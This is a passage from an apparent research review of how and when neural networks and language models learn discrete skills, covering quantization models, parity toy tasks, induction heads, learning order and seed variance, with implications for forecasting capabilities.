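| 1 billion | 1,000 | 10^12 | 3 × 10^23 |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 10^13 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 10^12 | 3 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 10 billion | 10^13 | 3 × 10^25 |

Because the formula squares both quantities, a forecaster who misjudges the frequency by a factor of 3 will misjudge the compute by a factor of 9. If the forecaster also misjudges the number of examples by a factor of 3 and the two errors compound, the compute estimate will be off by a factor of 81. The formula also implies that developers who want to keep a skill out of a model would raise the compute at which it appears a hundredfold by removing 90% of the text that teaches it.

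The calculation assumes that data is the bottleneck, so it holds only if the network has room for the skill. This condition does not get harder to meet as runs grow, provided that parameters grow in proportion to tokens. With ten times as many of each, the number of quanta common enough to learn grows by a factor of only 10^(1/(1+α)), which is about 6 to 8 for the values of α above. A small model trained for longer is more likely to run out of room. At 200 tokens per parameter, the skill in the first row would take just 3 × 10^22 FLOP, but only if a model of 5 billion parameters has room for it.

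The number of examples needed to learn a skill is unlikely to be constant. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more efficiently, but their model treats parameters and data as independent limits. The Pythia results can't settle how many examples a quantum needs, because every model in the series saw about the same 300 billion tokens. A quantum that only the larger models learned was just as frequent in the training of the smaller ones. The inverse relation between frequency and learning time is also approximate. On the team's artificial task, a skill with frequency p took time proportional to p^(−0.81) to learn. If that held for text, a skill ten times rarer would need about 42 times the compute instead of 100.

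### Counting a skill that no model has

Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast capabilities by estimating how often a skill would help predict the training text. No one has a good way to estimate this for a skill that models still lack. Gradient clustering doesn't work because it starts from tokens that the model already predicts well. It would be better to compare a large model that has the skill with a small one that lacks it, because the tokens that the large model predicts much better include those that use the skill. This could help a developer who is about to train a similar model, but not the first developer to reach the skill, because the comparison requires a model that already has it.

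The relevant tokens for forecasting a skill are those that only that skill makes easier to predict. Counting text on a related topic doesn't isolate them. Most tokens in a virology paper, for example, depend on grammar, common phrases and general biology. A count can also miss relevant tokens that appear in unexpected places. Addition helps predict what follows strings such as "212 + 345 =", which are easy to search for, but it also helps with the last line of an invoice or the totals in an election report. A forecaster who counted only equations would underestimate how common addition is and predict that the model would learn it later than it does.

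Experts could instead read random samples and mark the tokens that need the skill. To estimate its frequency to within about 10%, they would have to find about 100 cases. If one token in a billion needs the skill, they would have to read about 100 billion tokens. Searching by keyword or with an existing model would require much less reading, but it would mostly find the kinds of cases the searchers had already thought of.

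Even a perfect reader would have to decide what counts as one skill. If three-digit addition is ten quanta rather than one, each with a tenth of the uses but the same threshold, the forecast compute rises by a factor of 100. The theory treats quanta as indivisible but gives no rule for recognizing one in advance. This is a particular problem for dangerous capabilities, which usually combine many skills. Planning a chemical synthesis may take thousands of quanta, most of which a model will have learned from harmless text. The forecast then depends on which necessary quantum is learned last, and that is hard to know.

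An expert might still be able to place a narrow skill within a factor of ten, which means a factor of 100 in compute. That estimate could rule out the skill in a very small model, but a developer could rarely use it to predict whether the next model will have the skill.

### Common skills that are hard to learn

So far the only reason for a late arrival has been rarity. But a skill can be useful on a large share of text and still arrive late because networks find it difficult. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add difficulty to the model. From an approximation to gradient descent, they derive a learning time for each quantum:

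T ∝ κ/p

Here p is the share of examples that need the quantum, and κ is the quantum's conditional complexity. κ measures how much progress the network must make to acquire the quantum and how weakly each relevant example pushes the network toward it. The complexity is conditional because it depends on what the network already knows. They give the example of the function x^8, which is hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that has learned to square a number and can do so three times. A network may be unable to learn some quanta until it has learned others.

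*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a hierarchy of rules generates the data. Each of v symbols can expand in m different ways at each of L levels, and the network must infer the label at the top from the result. Every example exercises this skill, so its frequency is 1, but the network still needs about v × m^L examples before its error drops. If v and m are both 10, that is 10,000 examples for three levels and 10 million for six.

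The last row of the table shows the effect on a forecast. A skill that helps on one token in a thousand but needs 10 billion examples is learned at the same compute as one that is ten million times rarer and needs 1,000. A forecaster who counted how often the first skill is used and assumed it needed only 1,000 examples would expect even tiny models to have it. When they didn't, the forecaster might wrongly conclude that networks of this kind could never learn it.

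Smooth loss curves partly limit such surprises. Developers would notice a sudden 2-nat drop in loss on one token in 100. They could easily miss the same drop on one token in 1,000, even though that skill would come up a billion times in a trillion tokens. The curve would also show no visible break if the network learned a common skill gradually or in parts.

Difficulty also changes the exponents. Minniti and colleagues show that if quantum k needs a number of examples proportional to k^δ, the exponent for data becomes α/(1 + α + δ). With α = 0.083, a δ between about 0.3 and 1.2 would reproduce the slow improvement that Michaud and colleagues measured during Pythia's training. But δ is a free constant that nobody has measured independently on text, so this agreement is only weak evidence for the model.

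Minniti and colleagues tested their account on a task with a known structure, turning numerals into English words. They trained a three-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 300 numbers and looked for groups of examples that improved together. The groups learned later tended to be less frequent and to involve changes in more parts of the network, as the theory predicts. The number of parts involved is only a rough stand-in for κ, and the team has not yet tried the method on natural language.

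In a second experiment, a ten-layer transformer was tested on naming numbers with zeros inside them, such as 3002, which were rare in its training set. It named only 61.7% of a separate test set correctly. The team then wrote a short program for naming numbers, trained a small network with the structure of that program, and used the network's internal signals as additional training targets for the transformer. Accuracy on the same test rose to 89.0%, although the transformer had seen no more examples of such numbers. A forecast based on how often a skill appears in text can therefore predict that the skill will emerge later than it does, if the developer also changes how the model learns it.

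## Toy tasks in which skill learning can be calculated

Because no one can count how often text requires each skill, researchers have built artificial tasks in which they choose the skills, how common each one is and how they depend on each other. They can then check whether a theory predicts when a network will learn each skill.

### Sparse parity

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are ones, and 0 otherwise. In the sparse parity task, a network receives a string of bits and has to give the parity of just a few of them. The relevant positions are always the same, but the network has to discover them from examples. For example, if positions 2, 3 and 7 matter, the relevant bits in the string 01101001 are 1, 1 and 0, so the answer is 0. Flipping any one of these three bits changes the answer to 1.

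The task is hard because knowing only some of the relevant positions doesn't improve predictions. A network that uses positions 2 and 3 but ignores position 7 does no better than chance, since the seventh bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If three of 100 positions are relevant, there are 161,700 possible sets. During training, the loss typically stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply.

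Michaud and colleagues tested the quantization model on multitask sparse parity, which combines 500 of these problems into one task. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by 100 task bits. The active control bit identifies the subtask, and each subtask has its own three relevant task bits. Each subtask is a quantum whose frequency the experimenters know exactly. Control bit i is on with probability proportional to i^(−1.4), so α is 0.4 and the first subtask is about 6,000 times as common as the last.

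They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then fell suddenly, usually earlier for more common subtasks, while the mean loss fell smoothly. In a similar experiment with 64 two-bit parities, Minniti and colleagues found that the fall in mean loss was 22.6 times as drawn out as the typical fall on one subtask.

The exponents matched the theory less well. With α = 0.4, the loss should have fallen during training with an exponent of 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. This is partly because learning time on this task was proportional to p^(−0.81) rather than 1/p, but that alone would raise the exponent only to 0.35. The finite list of subtasks may explain some of the rest. Once a network has learned the first 100, the remaining 400 have less than half the total weight that an infinite tail would have, so the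 loss falls faster than a true power law.

When the team varied α, the exponent for parameters was below the predicted value for small α and above it for large α. They suspect that larger networks train differently in addition to having more capacity. The exponent for data was well above the prediction for small α. But the number of subtasks learned from D examples, including those learned after the mean test loss had reached its minimum, was approximately proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), as the theory predicts. The theory therefore predicted the number of skills a network would learn, which is what forecasting capabilities requires, better than it predicted the network's loss.

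### A model with an exact solution

The quantization model assumes that skills appear suddenly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive this from the mathematics of training. For each skill k they define a function g_k(x), which is +1 or −1 depending on the parity when control bit k is on, and 0 otherwise. The output of their model is

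f(x) = Σ_k a_k b_k g_k(x)

where a_k and b_k are trainable numbers that start small. The model is multilinear, which means that the output is linear in each of these numbers if the others stay fixed. The product R_k = a_k b_k is the strength of skill k, and training should bring it to a target value S. Only one control bit is on at a time, so the skills do not affect each other.

The gradient for a_k is proportional to b_k, and the reverse. While both are small, the strength barely grows. Each then speeds up the growth of the other until the strength approaches its target. The solution is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

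R_k(T)/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) × e^(−2η p_k S T))

Here η is the learning rate, p_k the skill's frequency and T the training time. The strength is halfway to its target at

T_k = ln(S/R_k(0) − 1) / (2η p_k S)

A skill that is half as common therefore takes twice as long to learn. The formula also implies that learning is more sudden, relative to T_k, when the initial strength is smaller. If the initial strength is 1% of the target, the skill is 10% learned at about 0.5 T_k and 90% learned at about 1.5 T_k. If it is a millionth of the target, these points are at about 0.84 and 1.16 T_k. With one trainable number per skill instead of two, there would be no flat stretch, and the skill would improve fastest at the start.

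This model has the skills built in, whereas a real network must find the relevant bits. Nam and colleagues therefore added a constant that slows learning, and trained a network on a single skill to measure the slowdown, which was a factor of 22. Without further fitting, they then predicted when a two-layer network would learn each of five skills, where the kth skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−1.6). By the formula, the fifth skill should take 13 times as long to learn as the first. The predictions matched the times at which the skills began to appear, but the network took longer to perfect each one because its neurons learned at different speeds.

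They made similar predictions for data and model size. The single-skill network needed about 800 examples, so the most common of the five skills should require a training set of about 1,350 examples and the rarest about 17,700. Four hidden neurons were enough for one skill, so 20 should be enough for all five. Both predictions were roughly right. The results for model size varied more between runs, because some networks used their limited neurons on a rare skill before learning a common one.

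The model also gives the best way to divide compute C, which Nam and colleagues define as model size N times training time T. Training should last just long enough to learn the rarest skill that a model of size N has room for, so T is proportional to N^(1+α) and C to N^(2+α). The loss then falls as C^(−α/(2+α)). With α = 0.34, if compute increases tenfold, the model should be 2.7 times as large and trained for 3.7 times as long. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing both by a factor of about 3.2.

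Nam and colleagues watched a network learn one skill and used the result to predict when it would learn others. In their task, a skill's frequency in the data determines when the network learns it, and anyone can count that frequency before training by looking at the control bits. The constants in the prediction require a training run on a skill of the same difficulty. All five skills were parities of three bits, so one calibration served for all of them. This method would be harder to apply to text, which has no control bits and whose skills differ in difficulty.

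### Skills that compete during training

Learning time need not be inversely proportional to frequency, even for two equally hard skills. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times that inverse proportionality would predict, and it improved quickly only once the network had finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues call this the Domino effect.

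They explain it with three models, each simpler than the one before. In the Geometry model, each skill is a direction in the space of the network's parameters, and the skill level is how far the network has moved in that direction. The outcome depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. With plain gradient descent, the common and rare skills do not interfere, and learning time is roughly proportional to 1/p. Sign descent uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient and changes every parameter by the same amount. The common skill determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it. The rare skill then advances at full speed, so it takes about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it is. Adam, the type of optimiser usually used for language models, falls between the two. Liu and colleagues' parity networks used Adam, and so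 did those of Michaud and colleagues, which may be why their learning times grew as p^(−0.81).

The Resource model leaves out the directions and treats learning as a limited resource that the skills share. If u_i is the part of skill i that the network has not yet learned, then

du_i/dt = −η × p_i u_i / (Σ_j p_j u_j + N₀)

Each skill's share of effort is proportional to its frequency times the part still to be learned, and N₀ represents wasted effort. For two skills with frequencies 1 and 0.1 and no wasted effort, the equation gives 90% mastery of the common skill at time 1.1/η and of the rare one at 1.9/η, a ratio of 1.7. With N₀ = 0.1 the ratio is 3.1, and as N₀ grows it approaches 10, the ratio for plain gradient descent. In simulations, N₀ depended on the learning rate, the batch size and the gradient noise, but not on how the frequencies were distributed.

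The Domino model assumes that the network learns skills strictly one after another. If each skill takes the same time to learn once the previous one is finished, the number of skills learned is proportional to training time, and the loss falls with an exponent of α instead of α/(1+α). For α = 0.4, this raises the predicted exponent from 0.29 to 0.4, closer to the 0.45 that Michaud and colleagues measured. The Domino effect is probably not the full explanation, though, because in simulations of the Geometry model it was clear only for the first few skills and only when frequencies fell steeply from one skill to the next.

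Frequency still determines the order in which these models learn skills, so a forecaster could predict the order before training by counting how often each skill is used. Predicting when each skill is learned would also require N₀, which comes from observing a training run with the same optimiser settings. A forecaster who assumed that learning time is proportional to 1/p would predict that rare skills appear later than they do.

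### Tasks with several parts

Most useful tasks require several skills at once. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this with diffusion models, which generate images from a description. The images showed circles or triangles, red or blue, large or small. The team left some of the eight combinations out of the training data, including small blue triangles, and tested when during training the model could draw them. The model drew rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass over the data, but drew nearly everything in red until about the tenth. It began to draw small blue triangles at around the fortieth.

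Okawa and colleagues measured success on a combination by multiplying the success rates for shape, colour and size. The product is 12.5% if each rate is 50%, 51% if each is 80%, and 86% if each is 95%. The product rises most abruptly when the model learns one attribute late, as it did with colour. With shape and size at 95% and colour at 10%, the average of the three rates is 67% but the product is only 9%. If colour then rises to 95%, the product rises to 86%.

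This experiment can't show that abilities combine multiplicatively, because the team built the multiplication into the score. The choice is reasonable, since a red triangle is wrong when the request was for a blue one. A score that gives partial credit looks smoother but can mislead. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 10 + 11. A score that averages the errors in the two digits rates 22 and 11 as equally good, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21.

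To see how the number of parts affects timing, Okawa and colleagues consider a task with n independent parts, each with a probability p of being learned at every step. The probability that the network has learned all of them by step t is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

If p is 1%, a single part has a 50% chance of being learned after 69 steps. Learning all the parts of a three-part task with the same probability takes 157 steps, and a thirty-part task takes 376, only 2.4 times as long. Complicated tasks may therefore become possible soon after their parts do. In practice the parts are rarely equally hard, and the hardest one largely determines when the whole task becomes possible.

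This lets forecasters predict a combination that no model can yet produce. They need a complete list of the parts and a success rate for each. They can measure these rates on smaller models or earlier in the same run, but not before any training. When there are many parts, small errors in the rates become large errors in the prediction. With thirty parts, a success rate of 97% on each gives 40% on the whole task, while 99% gives 74%.

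Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of training images for particular combinations. About 10 large blue circles were enough for the model to learn to change colours, but it learned to change shapes only after the number of large red triangles passed a higher threshold. They suggest that developers may not need to remove every harmful example from the training data if the number left is below the threshold. However, the colour result shows that the threshold can be very low, and nobody knows it in advance.

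### Percolation in an artificial language

In the models above, each skill or part has its own frequency or success rate. Lubana and colleagues instead trained transformers on an artificial language in which many tasks depend on one shared structure. Sentences follow a grammar, and each entity can have only certain properties. For example, a man can walk, but a telephone can't. The team represented these rules as a graph with entities on one side, properties on the other and a line for each permitted pair.

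Once the model had learned the grammar and the rules about pairs, its performance on several tasks jumped at the same time. Lubana and colleagues use percolation theory, which Brill applied to clusters of data, to explain when this happens. Each new permitted pair that the network encounters in training adds a line to a graph. Once the number of lines passes a critical value, one cluster connects a large share of the graph, and the network has a basis for inferring pairs that it has not encountered.

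Graph theory gives this critical number for lines placed at random. With E entities, K properties and M lines, an average entity has M/E lines and an average property has M/K. Going from an entity to a property and on to other entities leads to about M²/(EK) new entities. The cluster keeps growing if this number is greater than 1, so the threshold is

M = √(E × K)

For 10,000 entities and 400 properties, the network would need to see 2,000 of the 4 million possible pairs. With four times as many properties, it would need to see twice as many pairs. Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicts how the point of emergence moves in their experiments when they change the structure of the data.

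Connectivity is a property of the data, so in principle a forecaster could measure it before training. For text, the forecaster would first have to know what to treat as entities and properties. Real pairs also aren't random, and the forecaster would have to assume that the network learns a pair soon after seeing it. More practically, Lubana and colleagues suggest identifying the structure shared by tasks that improve together, writing a test for it, and using the test to predict when another training run will show the same jump. This only works if an earlier run has already gone through the jump.

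### Parities that depend on other parities

A network may also need to learn some skills before it can learn others. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) changes multitask sparse parity so that several control bits can be on at once. With one control bit on, the network must find the parity of four bits out of 64. With all four on, it must find the parity of all 16 relevant bits. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 5 × 10^14 ways to choose 16.

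The team trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four simple tasks and the combined one, and 27 of them learned the combined task within 2 billion samples, usually within 200 million. Another 40 networks trained only on the combined task, and none learned it within 2 billion samples. This result contradicts any rule that predicts learning from frequency alone. The combined task made up a fifth of the mix, so the successful networks usually learned it within about 40 million examples, a fiftieth of the number seen by the networks that trained only on that task.

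The likely explanation is that a network with two hidden layers computes the four simple parities in the first layer and combines them in the second, so the last step requires a parity of only four values. This can't be the whole explanation, because 19 of the networks with only one hidden layer also learned the combined task from the mix, though much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and point out that developers of self-driving cars do not need to train them on a broad collection of text.

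If real skills behave this way, removing all text on a dangerous subject's elementary parts might delay the dangerous skill more than removing examples of the skill itself. A small specialised model's failure to learn a skill would also be weak evidence that a general model will fail. Forecasters who want to use prerequisites would need to know which skills depend on which. Experimenters know this for parities, but for text the known methods rely on observing the order in which existing models learn skills.

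That order can change with the data. Minniti and colleagues built trees of parities in which the answer for each "child" combines its own parity with its parent's answer using the NAND operation, which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. When the child tasks were 1.1 times as common as the parent tasks, networks learned the parents first. When they were five times as common, networks learned most of the children first, apparently by finding a direct route to the answer. A forecaster who knew the whole tree but not how common each skill was in the training data could therefore still be wrong about which skills a network must learn first.

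## Whether language models learn skills as toy tasks do

Forecasting language models' skills as experimenters do in toy tasks would require four conditions. A model's abilities would have to come in separable units that can be counted. The model would have to learn each unit within a short stretch of training, so that forecasters could predict when it happens. Different models would have to learn the units in roughly the same order, so that a small model's training history could help predict a larger one's. And something measurable in the data would have to determine when a model learns each unit. Researchers have tested all four conditions on real language models, though mostly on small ones.

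### Induction heads and grammar

The best-known case of sudden learning in language models involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes heads that continue repeated sequences. If the name "Ada Byron" has appeared once in a text and "Ada" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "Byron". The mechanism needs two heads. A head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The induction head, in a later layer, uses these records to find the token that followed "Ada" and copies it. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it is a general procedure rather than a list of memorized phrases.

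"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 transformers, measuring how much each benefited from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. In models of every size with more than one layer, most of the benefit appeared within a short window early in training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time shifted the benefit to that time. Removing the heads from small trained models greatly reduced the benefit. The paper describes the evidence as causal for small models but correlational for large ones.

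Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a similar window for grammar in BERT, a model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. They trained it three times, varying the initial weights and other random choices. In each run the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Early in this drop, some attention heads started linking grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. Soon afterwards the model began to improve on BLiMP, a test in which it should give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical near-copy. When Chen and colleagues added a penalty that kept these heads from forming, the model never improved on complex grammar. The heads therefore seem to be a prerequisite, like the simple parities that networks needed before they could learn the combined one.

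These cases are clear because the skills help on so much text that learning them changes the average loss. Learning a rarer skill would not cause a visible bump in the average loss curve.

### Looking beneath the average

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden learning during periods when the loss curve is smooth. Tracking the loss on single tokens is not enough when the tokens are polygenic (dependent on several skills). They therefore divided each token's loss by direction in the space of the network's parameters. If the parameters move by Δθ between two checkpoints (saved copies of the model), the change in loss on token x that comes from movement along direction b is approximately

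(b · ∇L(x)) × (b · Δθ) + a correction for curvature

where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on that token. They chose directions in which the overall loss curved most sharply, and then grouped tokens whose histories along the same direction looked alike.

They first tried this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position, but it did not isolate the skill of carrying a 1. In the group with the most carries, only 51% of tokens involved one. When they split the loss by direction, 97% of tokens in the best group involved a carry. About 36% of the groups had the sharpest bend in their loss curves after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off.

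Next they trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 directions they kept, at least one group of tokens fitted a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This supports the idea that smooth curves hide separate events, but the test for a hidden breakthrough is lenient. It finds the sharpest bend in each curve and checks when it happened, but sets no minimum sharpness. The method also needs many checkpoints from a completed run, and Kangaslahti and colleagues say that it may currently require too many resources for large models.

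There is also evidence against sudden learning. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that even tasks whose scores jump from one model size to the next improve gradually during the training of a single model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, which tracked individual prompts in Pythia models, suggests how this could be consistent with sudden learning. The probability of the correct token rose abruptly on each prompt, but at different times for different prompts from the same task, so an average over hundreds of prompts would rise gradually. If so, the task as a whole would have no single moment of learning for a forecaster to predict.

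### The order of 91 tasks

The evidence for a stable learning order is better. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the "implicit curriculum hypothesis", that models learn skills in a consistent order even though nobody arranges the training text to teach them that way. They tested about 20 checkpoints from each of ten open models, which came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Of their 91 tasks, 53 were simple, such as changing "run" to "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combined simple tasks in sequence, such as translating a word and then capitalizing it. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy passed 80%.

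Copying came first in every family, followed by changes of case, word forms and then translation, with multi-step arithmetic and the harder combinations last. The rank correlation between two models' orders, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models. It was 0.87 for Amber and Crystal, two models of the same size whose training data emphasized ordinary language and code respectively. Changing how common the tasks were could reverse the order in the parity trees of Minniti and colleagues, but the difference between Amber's and Crystal's training data was evidently too small to do this for most elementary tasks.

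Forecasters would want to use a small model to predict a much larger one, but the order in which models learned tasks was less consistent across such differences in size. The lowest correlation, 0.64, was between the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2. Even this figure may overstate the agreement, because all the tasks a model never learned tied for last place, which raises the correlation when two models fail at the same tasks.

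The result also depends on how learning is defined. When the team set the threshold for learning at a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They prefer the fixed threshold because a weak model can reach half of its best score and still be unable to do the task. This is a good reason, but it means the stable order applies to reaching a useful level of performance, not to the first signs of improvement.

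In 54 of 76 cases, a combined task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. It emerged before one part in 19 cases and before both in three, all of which involved finding a first letter. In the team's example of the simple version, the model finds the first letter of a whole sentence, while the combined versions use a single word, which may be easier. So experimenters can know exactly how they built a task and still not know which parts a model needs to learn first.

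Liu, Sun and colleagues also tried to predict a task's learning curve from the model's internal activity. They averaged the activity over prompts the model answered correctly, which gave one vector (a list of numbers) per task. They left out a combined task and predicted its accuracy at each checkpoint from the accuracies of the other tasks, giving more weight to those with similar vectors. Over 26 such tasks, the squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model, and the average error was 7 to 20 percentage points.

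The predictions were much worse when the team used only simple tasks. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the squared correlation fell only from 0.77 to 0.69, but the average error tripled from 7 to 21 points. Squared correlation measures whether two curves have the same shape, so the simple tasks predicted fairly well when accuracy would rise, but not how high it would be. A more important limitation for forecasting is that the method needs prompts that the model answers correctly, so it can reconstruct how a model acquired a skill but can't predict when models will acquire a skill that none has learned yet.

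### The same model with different seeds

Most scaling studies train one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from random variation between training runs. But Pythia's developers trained several sizes repeatedly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* used ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the prompt contained a list of numbers and then the same list without its last number, which the model had to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at widely varying points in training. Larger models learned earlier on average.

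The study traces the variation to attention. For each prompt, the researchers took the last checkpoint that failed and the first that succeeded, and copied only the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. This recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the network was therefore nearly able to do the task, but lacked information about which earlier tokens to use. Finding the right tokens is like finding the relevant bits in a parity task, where partial progress brings little reward and the time needed depends partly on the starting point.

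Artificial tasks show that this search takes longer when the input is longer. In one task, each cell in a row changes according to its own state and those of its neighbours, and the model must predict the next row. The rule is equally simple for rows of any length, but models trained on longer rows went longer without progress. With 512 cells, the model learned nothing in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the correct cells, it started to improve after about 100 steps, whatever the row length. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derive a more exact rule for a simplified transformer, in which the time before an induction head forms grows as the square of the context length.

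Context length is the kind of measurable cause a forecaster needs, because it is known before training. But it would not be enough to predict when a model will learn a particular skill from text, because the model may need only a few of the tokens in its context and nobody has a general way to list them in advance.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues used far more seeds, 200 for each model size, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned a general method and one of models that mostly failed. A plot of a single seed's scores against model size could therefore show either a smooth rise or a sudden jump.

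They found the same split in a larger model. Training 80 copies from scratch would have cost too much, so they started each copy from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, reset the weights of its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. When 5% of the mix was exam questions, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, some still did, but others scored 25% or more, which is what random guessing achieves with four options. With more than 20% exam questions, all the copies scored around 25% or better. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version reached this level with 10% exam questions.

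This experiment provides little evidence about knowledge because, according to Zhao and colleagues, the copies near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so the split was between models that answered with a valid option and models that didn't. The clusters are not merely a product of all-or-nothing scoring, since the loss on the exam answers also had more than one peak. The ordinary training loss had only one. This difference counts against the idea that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities. At least near the size at which a skill first appears, the average loss may not reveal which models have it.

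A larger network does not always make the outcome more predictable. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order, and the test used sentences for which the two rules give different answers. Nearly all three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they consistently applied the word-order rule.

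Training runs don't always vary this much. Chen and colleagues' three BERT runs learned grammar in almost the same window of training. Liu, Sun and colleagues cite a study of 50 additional Pythia runs that found consistent phases of learning across seeds and model sizes. Luck seems to matter most for particular skills in models that are barely large enough to learn them.

### How the order can be stable when the timing is random

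Models can learn skills in a stable order even if the timing is random, because some skills usually take much longer to learn than others. If copying usually takes a billion tokens and multi-step arithmetic usually takes 300 billion, either number could double or halve by chance without changing which skill comes first. A larger model that learns everything three times as fast would also learn the skills in the same order.

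The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that the usual learning times of different skills vary with a standard deviation of σ_s on a logarithmic scale, and that luck adds a separate variation of σ_r for each skill in each run. The correlation between the logarithms of the learning times in two runs is then

σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_r²)

If σ_s corresponds to a factor of 10 and σ_r to a factor of 3, the correlation is 0.81. This happens to equal the average that Liu, Sun and colleagues found, although their models also differed in data and design. So a forecaster could rank skills very well and still be off by a factor of 3 or more in predicting when a given run will learn one of them.

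By the same figures, the ranking is more reliable for skills whose usual learning times are further apart. A skill that usually takes 100 times as long as another would come later in more than 99% of runs, but one that usually takes twice as long would come later in only about two runs out of three. If only luck separates the skills, they have no stable order. In a parity task from the sparse-attention study, where all the parts were equally common and equally hard, models trained from different seeds learned them in different orders.

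### A probability at each scale

For a skill that some runs learn and others don't, a forecast needs a probability q at each scale and the score that a successful run would reach. The expected score is

q × (score if learned) + (1 − q) × (score if not learned)

If 40% of runs learn the skill and score 90%, and the rest score zero, the expected score is 36%, which no single run gets. As models grow, the probability that a run learns the skill may rise smoothly while the most common score jumps from zero to 90%. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition task, where the first successes came from models well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A forecaster who had trained one model of each size would probably have overestimated the minimum size needed to learn addition.

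Estimating q takes many runs. If ten models of one size all fail, the 95% upper bound on q is still about 26%. Lowering that bound to 10% would require 29 failures with no successes. Developers can afford to train that many small models, but not that many of the largest, so they would have to extrapolate q from small sizes, where it may be zero for the skills that matter most.

If ten developers independently train models at a scale where q, the chance that a run learns the skill, is 10%, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the models has it. A regulator worried about a dangerous capability would therefore need to look at smaller models than a company checking whether its next model will probably be useful.

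### What toy models are for

Toy tasks are deliberately simple. *Physics of Skill Learning* compares its models to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. The paper acknowledges that treating skills as independent may not be fully realistic, but adopts the assumption because it makes the behaviour simple enough to understand. On this view, a toy model is useful if it suggests a mechanism and predicts a curve that researchers can check in a real network.

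Induction heads are the best example of a toy result carrying over to large models. Researchers first worked out the mechanism in two-layer, attention-only transformers, and Olsson and colleagues then found heads with the same behaviour in much larger models. Toy results on summing many sudden improvements likewise gave Kangaslahti and colleagues a reason to look for such improvements beneath a smooth loss curve. In both cases, researchers used the simple model to decide what to look for in a large one, and what they found there could have contradicted the simple model.

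The main objection is that nobody defines the skills in language the way experimenters define them in toy tasks. The boundaries are uncertain even for something as simple as copying. The sparse-attention study compared the 16 most important heads for different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter Pythia models. On average, two prompts had only about six of these heads in common, though chance would give just one or two. What looks like a single skill to a person therefore seems to be several partly overlapping ones in the model. Minniti and colleagues point out that a sudden improvement on a task doesn't show whether the model has acquired one reusable computation or several at once.

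Researchers have tried to handle this in two ways, but each lacks something a forecast needs. Liu, Sun and colleagues chose their tasks in advance, so they could compare models on the same list, but they do not claim that models learn in these units. Kangaslahti and colleagues derived groups of tokens from the model, but could find and label them only after training. A forecaster could avoid defining skills by predicting the score on a fixed test, but most tests draw on many skills at once, so this requires a theory of how skills combine.

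## The skill-graph theory: combining skills as loss falls

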